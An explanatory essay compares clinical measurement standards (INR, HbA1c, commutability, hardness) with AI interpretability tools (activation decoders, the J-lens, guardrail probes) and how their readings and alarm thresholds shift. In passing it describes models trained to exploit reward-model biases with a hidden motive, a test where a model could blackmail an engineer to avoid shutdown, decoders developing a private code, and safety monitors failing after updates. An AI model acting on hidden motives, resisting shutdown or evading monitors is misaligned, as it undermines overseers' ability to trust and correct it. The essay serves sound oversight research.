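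Van den Besselaar and colleagues propose to stop the chain from getting longer. Under their plan, the new batch is the primary one and, together with the manual technique, defines the INR. A few laboratories will use it only to calibrate secondary batches, which manufacturers will then use. The tenth secondary batch would still be one comparison away from the primary batch, so in the example above it would carry an error of 1% instead of 3.2%. There are 23,278 ampoules of the primary batch, which should last at least 20 years. The plan limits error in future comparisons, but comparing a new INR with one from 2015 still requires the old links and includes any error in them.

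### One blood test on two scales

HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at a particular site. Its level reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and doctors use it to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Some laboratories report it as a percentage and others in millimoles per mole, and the two scales give different proportions for the same blood. A value of 48 mmol/mol means that 48 in 1000 haemoglobin molecules carry the glucose, or 4.8%, but the same blood reads 6.5% on the percentage scale.

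*Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* explains that the percentage scale is higher because it is based on an old method that could not separate HbA1c from some other products. Later instruments could separate them, but manufacturers adjust the results to match the old numbers because a large American trial had used the old scale to relate blood sugar to the risk of complications. *Interactions between kidney disease and diabetes* describes how the US standardisation programme ties today's results to that trial. Doctors can therefore still apply the trial's findings directly, although the percentage is not literally true.

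The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) took the other route. It defined HbA1c strictly by its chemical structure and established a reference method in 2002. A "master equation" joins the two scales:

percent = 0.0915 × (mmol/mol) + 2.15.

For 48 mmol/mol, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the conversion gives 4.39 + 2.15 = 6.54, which rounds to 6.5%. Converting 6.5% back gives 47.5 mmol/mol, so rounding alone can shift a result near the threshold by 0.5 mmol/mol.

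Because the conversion includes the constant 2.15, ratios differ between the two scales. A fall from 96 to 48 mmol/mol halves a patient's HbA1c on one scale, but the same change on the other scale is from 10.9% to 6.5%, a fall of 40%. Differences convert consistently, so a drop of 10 mmol/mol is always a drop of 0.9 percentage points.

The American and IFCC networks recheck the equation by measuring the same blood samples and seeing whether the pairs of results still fall on the line. This is possible only because both networks are still running. Each also has to be stable, or a change in one would look like an error in the equation. On the IFCC side, *Establishment and international comparison of reference methods for glycated hemoglobin* describes two rounds of comparisons in 2024, in which 15 reference laboratories each measured five samples. The target for each sample was the median of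 all the results, so the comparisons would not reveal a drift that most of the laboratories shared.

Agreement at the top of the system carries over reasonably well to ordinary laboratories. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals in the Diagnosis of Endocrine Disorders* reports a European survey of 2,166 such laboratories, in which the average bias was low but individual laboratories differed.

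### When the reference behaves unlike the samples

Everyone in the thromboplastin study used fresh plasma, which is inconvenient to collect and does not keep. The operators also tested four samples of freeze-dried plasma, which is much easier to use. Those samples alone would have given the new batch an index of 1.24, about 15% higher than the 1.08 from fresh plasma.

With an error of that size, someone with a true INR of 3.0 would have had a reported value of about 3.5, and a doctor might have reduced a dose that was correct. The freeze-dried results alone would not have revealed the error, because the eight operators' values had a spread of only 3%, about the same as with fresh plasma. The error arose because freeze-dried plasma responded differently to the two reagents. One freeze-dried sample had an INR of 3.34 with the old standard and 2.82 with the new one, while the patients' fresh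 samples averaged about 2.8 with both.

Metrologists call a reference material commutable when the same amount of the measurand produces the same response in the material as in a routine sample. *Commutability study on three CRMs* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) gives this definition and adds that commutability applies to a material with respect to a pair of measurement procedures. A material can therefore be commutable for two instruments but not for a pair that includes a third.

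Freeze-dried plasma is unsuitable for carrying a value from one reagent to another, but it can still show how repeatable operators' measurements are. Van der Helm and colleagues used it for this in their uncertainty paper because operators can measure identical material on many days.

Commutability fails most easily where natural samples are scarce. Patients infected with cytomegalovirus cannot supply enough material, so producers grow the virus in tissue culture. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that the WHO standard behaved differently in whole blood, and cites commercial materials that work for some pairs of tests but not others. AI researchers are also short of natural cases, so they test probes on models deliberately trained to have a hidden property. A probe may respond differently to these models than to one that acquired the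 property on its own.

Calibrating with a commutable reference material can bring methods into much closer agreement. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* reports that one WHO material was commutable for six methods of measuring soluble transferrin receptor, a marker of iron deficiency. Calibrating with it reduced the differences between methods on a single patient sample from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L. A new batch of a material may behave differently from the old one, so its commutability also needs checking. An IFCC working group has issued *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* for this purpose.

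### When the procedure is the definition

Some measurands do not exist apart from the procedure for measuring them. Hardness is the standard example. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone lightly into a piece of metal, increases the force, returns to the light force and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is

100 − (depth / 0.002 mm),

so a depth of 0.080 mm gives a hardness of 60. If the machine holds the full force for longer, the cone sinks further and the number falls. Neither number is closer to the "true" hardness, because there isn't one. The rules fix the holding time so that a supplier and a customer get the same answer. The numbers also only put metals in order, and a metal at 60 is not twice as hard as one at 30.

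JCGM accepts a measurement procedure as the reference for a traceable result, and requires a unit only where the quantity is more than a ranking. For hardness, laboratories calibrate the machine's force, depth and time measurements against ordinary units, and check the shape of the cone it presses into the metal. They then test the whole machine on metal blocks whose hardness a national institute has determined with its own machine. This test can catch faults that the separate checks miss.

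A scale of this kind lasts only as long as people can carry out the procedure. This is why the thromboplastin laboratories still use the "manual tilt tube" technique, where someone tilts a glass tube and watches for the clot. Each type of automated instrument would give a different index. Van der Helm and colleagues also point out that commercial instruments generally last less than 20 years, and the new standard should last longer than that. The drawback of the manual technique is that the results depend partly on the operator. Before the latest study, the operators attended workshops and did test rounds, and their typical disagreement on freeze-dried plasma was 3.2%, half that of the previous study.

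A decoder reading is also defined partly by a procedure, which is the grader and its instructions. By the tilt-tube laboratories' reasoning, a less capable grader that its owners can still run unchanged in ten years may suit a reference procedure better than the most capable one available today.

### References for named categories

Unlike hardness numbers, named categories such as blood groups, or "honest" and "deceptive", have no order, so there is no master equation for converting one set of categories into another. If laboratories move the boundary between categories, some old cases change category, and someone has to re-examine the cases to find out which.

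As the first section explained, NIST allows a classification to be traceable if the relevant community recognises the reference. That reference can be a set of examples. WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* notes that some WHO standards have no assigned value. One is a panel of DNA samples for factor V Leiden, a mutation that makes blood clot too easily. The three samples have zero, one and two copies of the mutation, and a laboratory checks whether its test can tell them apart.

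Error also builds up differently along a chain of classifications. Suppose an expert panel sorts items into two categories and is right 95% of the time in each. A laboratory's test matches the panel's labels 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the test is right

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time,

where the second term covers the cases in which the test's error happens to undo the panel's. A second test that matches the first one 90% of the time is right only 79% of the time. A long enough chain of such tests would end up no better than tossing a coin.

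The errors are often not independent, because a test trained on the panel's labels can reproduce the panel's mistakes. Comparing the test with the panel would not reveal those mistakes. For factor V Leiden, a laboratory can settle a disputed case by sequencing the DNA.

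## What conventions sit inside a reading from an activation decoder?

Nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, so no independent test can settle a disputed decoder reading of evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own instrument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anyone who wants to repeat a reading therefore needs to know every choice in the procedure, including the grader's instructions.

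### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation, which is a list of numbers, into a short English description. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description alone back into a list of numbers. If the new list is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

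Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two lists:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small loss. Nothing in the formula rewards a description for being true.

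Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / V,

where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The FVE depends on the texts used to measure it as well as on the instrument. If the loss is 0.19 on a varied collection of texts whose activations have a variance of 0.64, the FVE is 0.70. On a more uniform collection with a variance of 0.36, the same loss gives an FVE of 0.47. The FVE is also a poor scale for comparing different models. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tests of how informative they were.

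### Choices made before the first reading

The researchers read most activations about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. For one audit, they chose a layer just before the middle to study a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from that layer sometimes referred to these biases as a known phenomenon, which was the secret the auditor had to find. When an autoencoder was trained at the two-thirds layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the scoring system. The choice of layer therefore determined whether the model appeared to know what it was doing. Earlier research on the same kind of model had suggested the better layer, but auditors of a new model would not have such research to guide them.

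Another choice is how to scale the activation before feeding it in. The software scales each activation to length 1, which discards any information in its length. It then multiplies the activation by a fixed constant and puts it where the verbalizer would normally receive the vector for a word. By rule of thumb, the constant is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the verbalizer "meaningfully sensitive" to this constant and did not retune it during reinforcement learning.

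The verbalizer also needs initial training, because an untrained copy of the model responds to an activation with nonsense. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it for the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text breaks off. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through all the later training. Opus 4.5's selection of features may have persisted too. Using a newer model for the summaries would change the instrument, even if everything else stayed the same.

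The prompts are also conventions. The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to write four or five snippets of text, and the reconstructor's prompt presents the description as a text to be summarized. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's internal state is that of a model that has just read this fixed prompt with a description inside it. A learned formula then converts that state into the reconstruction, so a new prompt would need a new formula. The verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, so two readings of the same activation will usually differ.

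### How 50 tokens become a percentage

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. To get this number, the researchers take the transcript of the model's work on each problem and pick 50 random tokens from its responses, leaving out tool calls. The verbalizer then describes the activation at each token. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a long transcript would be impractical. A grader, which is another language model, judges the 50 descriptions one by one. If it flags any of them as referring to a test, the whole transcript counts as evaluation-aware.

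The researchers found it hard to write grading instructions that separate a reference to a test from a description of a task that resembles one. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as awareness because GPQA is a science benchmark, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. Someone else could reasonably choose a different rule, since a model can recognize a style of question without believing that anyone is testing it. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, disagreeing on five or six.

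The researchers also ran the procedure on transcripts of real use. It flagged 2 of 50 sampled transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and they treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged transcripts were about designing evaluations, so the decoder had probably picked up the topic of the text. If so, the floor depends partly on what users discuss. On claude.ai, the general chat service, the rate was below 1%.

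### What an any-of-50 rule does to small errors

Suppose a description wrongly draws a flag with probability p, and the errors at different tokens are independent. The chance of at least one false flag among 50 descriptions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^50.

| False flags per description | Any of 10 | Any of 50 | Any of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
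| 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |

Even with 97% agreement, the rule would wrongly count 78% of transcripts if the 3% of disagreements were all false flags, and typical ones. The readings from real use rule this out. Working backwards under the same assumption, a floor of 4% corresponds to one flag per 1,200 descriptions, or 0.08%, and the SWE-bench figure of 26% corresponds to 0.6%.

A hand check of 186 descriptions is much too small to detect rates like these. Even if the two authors had found no false flags among 186 descriptions that deserved none, the true rate could have been as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the rule would raise false alarms on 55% of transcripts.

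Suppose a developer switches to a grader that wrongly flags one extra description in 200. Repeating the hand check would find, on average, less than one such error. But the floor on Claude Code transcripts would rise from 4% to about 25%, which is nearly as high as the SWE-bench reading. The control transcripts are the better check on a new grader, so a developer needs to rerun them each time the grader changes.

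The assumption of independence is probably false, because the 50 descriptions come from one text, and something that causes an error at one token may cause errors at others. If either all 50 descriptions were wrong or none were, P would equal p. The real case probably lies between this and independence, so no formula can convert an any-of-50 reading into an any-of-10 reading. Someone who has kept the 50 separate verdicts can apply the any-of-10 rule directly.

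The rule can also miss real cases, especially in long transcripts. If a model's suspicion shows in 30 tokens out of 300, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include one of them. If it shows in 30 out of 3,000, the chance is only about 40%. A model that writes longer answers could therefore get a lower reading without being less suspicious. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the decoder reading was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly blame the sparse sampling, but they also found that tokens right next to the stated suspicion gave no sign of it.

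They call the any-of-50 rule "arbitrary" and say that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, and show that it moves in the expected direction when they make a test more or less obvious. This is sensible advice when the model, decoder and grader stay the same. It doesn't cover comparing this year's percentage with last year's, because any of the three may have changed.

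Anthropic's audit of the model with the hidden motive is a small example of the problem. Anthropic reports that an auditing agent with the autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. An earlier study had run a similar audit, but its grader gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. The researchers therefore added a clause to the grading instructions, checked the revised instructions against 22 reports they had graded by hand, and then froze them. They also used a different auditing agent, and warn that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

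### False statements in good descriptions

Many descriptions make plainly wrong statements about the text. The verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that statements that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise users to trust themes and repeated statements over any single claim.

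The any-of-50 rule does the opposite, since one mention at one token is enough. If the rule required two flagged tokens and flags were independent, the 4% floor would fall to about 0.1% and the SWE-bench reading from 26% to about 4%. Real awareness would presumably show at several tokens, so the SWE-bench reading would probably fall by less, but it could still change several-fold.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes false statements more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased under the same kind of training. Chen studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and used a different evaluation method, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Chen also proposes a different training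 signal that limits the increase. A decoder trained with that signal would need a new comparison with the old one.

A high reconstruction score does not show that a description is accurate, because a description can identify an activation without describing it, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat. The descriptions from a similar instrument, which Chalnev built independently, picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the conversion from activation to text and back works.

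The verbalizer and the reconstructor can also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers. The reconstructor came to depend on false wording, and the verbalizer supplied it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or order. But these changes leave false statements false, so the test could miss a code of the kind found in the artificial setting. They also deleted statements one at a time, which is a more relevant test. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy.

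### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and requests to guess the words before or after it. The user's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation to whatever vector the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

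h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the activation and h the oracle's own vector. The formula gives the added part the same length as h, so this instrument has no injection constant to tune, but the point of injection still matters. In the oracle for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, injecting one layer earlier lowered scores by 1% to 11%. For two smaller models it made no clear difference to the training loss.

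Results also depend on which tokens' activations the oracle receives. In one test, the model under study gives hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions found the word 4.4% of the time from the full sequence of activations and 21.6% of the time from a single well-chosen token. On most other tests, the full sequence worked better. Karvonen and colleagues note that an auditor who doesn't know the right answers may be unable to tell which selection to use.

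The wording of the question is a convention too. For the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, and an oracle can build a plausible reply around that suggestion whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their narrow training data probably made the problem worse.

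An oracle's tone doesn't help the user spot a weak answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express doubt. In machine-learning terms, they lack confidence calibration. Decoders called oracles also differ in design. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the oracle's vector instead of adding to it, and injects at a different layer.

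### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced it as a way to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

Imagine changing an activation very slightly and watching how the model's final layer responds. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the response. It varies from one text to another, because a model may use the same concept differently in each. The researchers therefore average it over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

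J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

To read an activation, the decoder multiplies it by a matrix J and applies the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The reading is the highest-scoring tokens. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The readings at successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the output.

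A J-lens reading needs no grader if the user knows which word to look for, but it still needs a cut-off. Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as present in some experiments if it ranked first at any layer and position, and in others if it ranked in the top ten. The first criterion is another any-of-many rule, though the rate was almost zero in their control, which had no instruction to think of the concept. For some analyses they also break an activation into a limited number of lens directions, usually 25 or fewer, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary".

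The table brings together the main choices in these published versions of the three decoders.

| Choice | Natural language autoencoder | Activation oracle | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Mostly two-thirds of the way through | Halfway for most tests | 25 evenly spaced layers |
| Material for fitting | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then activations from a large body of text | About a million examples, mostly with known answers | 1,000 prompts |
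| Handling of the activation | Scaled by a constant, replaces a word's vector | Matched in length, added after the second layer | Multiplied by an averaged matrix |
| Wording | Fixed prompts for both halves | The user's question | None, but only single tokens can appear |
| Criterion for a positive | Grader's instructions, then any of 50 tokens | Match with a known answer, or a grader | Rank in the list |

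Not everyone who uses the J-lens follows the July recipe. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a set of ready-made lenses, averages over 25 prompts and stops at the second-to-last layer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* used 30 text sequences and then 150. On that small, old model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, a simpler tool that leaves out the matrix J. The result hardly changed with more sequences, so a shortage of text may not be the reason. Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results held when they varied the number of texts, but they were studying much larger models.

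### A drop-in replacement

Three months after the J-lens was introduced, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They had found that some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. The new lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious tokens and uses a cleaner method of computing the Jacobian, taken from another revision, the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so they offer it as a "drop-in replacement".

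Filtering junk words out of a J-lens list can change the reading even when the model and the text stay the same. Suppose "fictional" is twelfth in the list and three of the words above it are junk. Removing those three moves "fictional" up to ninth, so it now counts as present under a top-ten rule.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* compares the two lenses on the same prompts in several open models and shows that their readings can differ widely. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. The R-lens had no advantage for the smallest models.

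These comparisons are the closest thing to a bridging study between the lenses, but they don't provide a way to convert old readings to new ones. When the volt changed in 2019, every voltage reading rose by the same 0.107 parts per million. Between the lenses, the shift is 12 layers in one case and 16 in another, and the new lens sometimes shows a concept that the old one missed completely, so an old reading has to be taken again to get its new value.

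The most doubtful readings are those in which a concept was absent, because both revisions are meant to show concepts that the J-lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens readings during some safety tests, and suppressing those representations could bring out malicious behavior. A developer might take the absence of such words as a sign that the model believed the test was real, but that inference depends on how reliably the lens finds them.

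Claims about where a concept first appears are also in doubt. The July paper reports that readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers and that coherent content emerges only after that. The R-lens comparison suggests that the instrument was at least partly responsible for this pattern. Any percentage that depends on a top-one or top-ten cut-off would also need to be measured again, as would comparisons in which a concept was present in one model and absent from the other.

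Positive readings are safer when independent evidence supports them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. A better lens might change the size of that effect, but the swap would still have changed the model's answer.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the July readings with the J++ lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's announcement reports that the new lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning on their own tests, but does not mention the earlier audits. What a repeat would check depends on whether the lens defines the quantity it measures or estimates something that exists independently of it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* separates the lens, which is a technique, from the thinking inside the model that it is meant to approximate.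 If the J-lens procedure defined the quantity, as the Rockwell procedure defines hardness, the J++ lens would measure a different quantity. Calling it an improvement assumes that there is a right answer independent of both lenses. The developers' test questions usually have a known answer, such as "Japan" in the sushi example, but nobody knows the right answer when the reading is of a model's suspicion that it is in a test.

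Both versions are now in use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November, still used the J-lens after the new version had come out. Five days later, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) described a family of lens variants and pointed readers to a table for choosing among them. The WorkspaceBench benchmark can help rank the lenses, but a ranking can't be used to convert one lens's readings into another's. Researchers who publish a reading therefore need to state which lens and version they used, and which texts the developers used to fit it.

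## Do probes and decoders still read correctly after the model changes?

When a developer updates a model, its activations change. A probe's weights and threshold may then no longer suit them, even though the probe itself hasn't worn down as the BIPM's metal standards did. In several experiments from 2026, researchers froze their probes, updated the model and measured how much worse the probes performed.

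### Ranking before and after an update

Most of these experiments judge a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what random guessing would give, and 1 is perfect.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse among harmless ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights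 called an adapter. Three of these kept the adapter separate, three merged the same adapters into the model, and one trained an adapter on a compressed model.

Duan tested each probe at six layers and trained five copies of it on different subsamples, so the plan had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three of the compression methods had no public Gemma version, which left 2,520 cells.

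Duan set the criteria for degradation before the full run. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a "big drop", and a probe that ended below 0.70 counted as no longer usable. Probes had to start at 0.75 or above to be eligible, and all of them did.

| Update | Updated models | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 7 | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
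| Adapter, kept separate | 6 | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter, merged | 6 | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter on a compressed model | 2 | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The cells are far from independent, since they come from only 21 updated models, and the last row comes from just two. But the gap between compression and fine-tuning is very wide. It appears in both models and remains when the cut-off for a big drop is set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07.

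Compression methods are designed to leave a model's outputs nearly unchanged, and they seem to leave its activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, but it rarely destroyed the information that the probes were reading. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models for 42 cells, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models still separated the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

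Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the model to remove personal information from text, so they probably altered the activations that the probe used. However, three others trained safety behavior, including refusals, and the refusal probes' performance barely changed. A typical personal-information probe also started lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.99 for a typical refusal probe, so a loss of just over 0.15 made it unusable.

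Duan also tried to predict the damage from facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the target, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For a type of update missing from the training data, the predicted order of damage had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real order, compared with 0.58 for the best table of simple averages. For a model missing from the training data, the gain was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.64. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to check first, but not to replace the checks.

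Realignment is the repair that takes the least effort, and it needs no labels. A developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then reads the converted activations. In a separate grid of 216 cells, realignment repaired all 111 that needed it.

Duan's definition of a repair was generous, requiring only that a probe recover half its lost AUROC or end above 0.70. Most results were better than that. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned almost exactly to their original 0.855. But the method works only if someone can still run the old model or has kept its activations for a set of prompts.

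### The same ranking, a different alarm rate

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but an alarm does. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve centered on 3. A developer sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of harmless prompts exceed. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the two means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

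false alarms = 1 − Φ(2.326 − μ₀),
missed cases = Φ(2.326 − μ₁),
AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √2).

An update now moves every score by the same amount. The difference between the means stays at 3, so the AUROC cannot change.

| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 25% |
| Up by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Down by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 63% |

On a service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day, the upward shift increases false alarms from 100 a day to about 920, and somebody would soon complain. With the downward shift, the probe misses nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts, but false alarms fall to about four a day, which looks like an improvement.

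In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found both failures in real updates. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze those thresholds, and measured the rates again after 16 public updates of open models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

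False alarms rose most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC slipped from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, as expected from an upward shift in its scores. A later update of the same model had the opposite effect, reducing detection from 73.8% to 36.5% while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had degraded.

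All nine cases in the first half of the study were updates of base models, and eight of them had a large change. In the second half, most of the nine cases were updates of models that already had some instruction tuning, and only three had a large change. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two halves, so the type of update may not be the reason for the difference.

In practice, the spread of the scores changes as well as the mean. Shire and Kim modeled this by replacing each harmless prompt's old score x with

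μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They then counted how many of the new values exceeded the threshold. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a shift alone. It was less accurate, at 77%, for the 22 combinations in which the rate had moved by more than that factor. In the example above, if the harmless scores spread out by 20% and their mean stays at 0, false alarms rise from 1% to 2.6%.

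A developer can detect a change in the false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting the alarms. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this method detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule built from Duan's AUROC criteria. Counting alarms wrongly flagged 11% of the other combinations.

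The repair is to choose a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts exceed on the updated model. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. But it does not restore the old detection rate. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% with the new threshold. The number of harmful prompts caught would fall by about 11% even if users behaved identically.

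Realignment did much worse on this test than on Duan's. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix in 27 cases, nine of which were fine-tunes of their own. One left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27, and the other did so in 13. A developer who realigns a probe still has to measure the false-alarm rate and probably reset the threshold.

### How much a threshold can promise

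A threshold set from a finite sample is uncertain even if the model never changes. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate lies near the tenth-highest score, and the true false-alarm rate has a standard uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the smallest number of harmless examples that can support a threshold. For 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless cases will raise an alarm, a developer needs 59. The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among the m harmless examples. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above it, the chance that none of the m did would be less than 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. For a 1% false-alarm rate at the same confidence, the minimum is 299.

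The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. One of Gao's four datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold for it. This is better than setting a threshold that can never trigger the alarm and then reporting zero false alarms.

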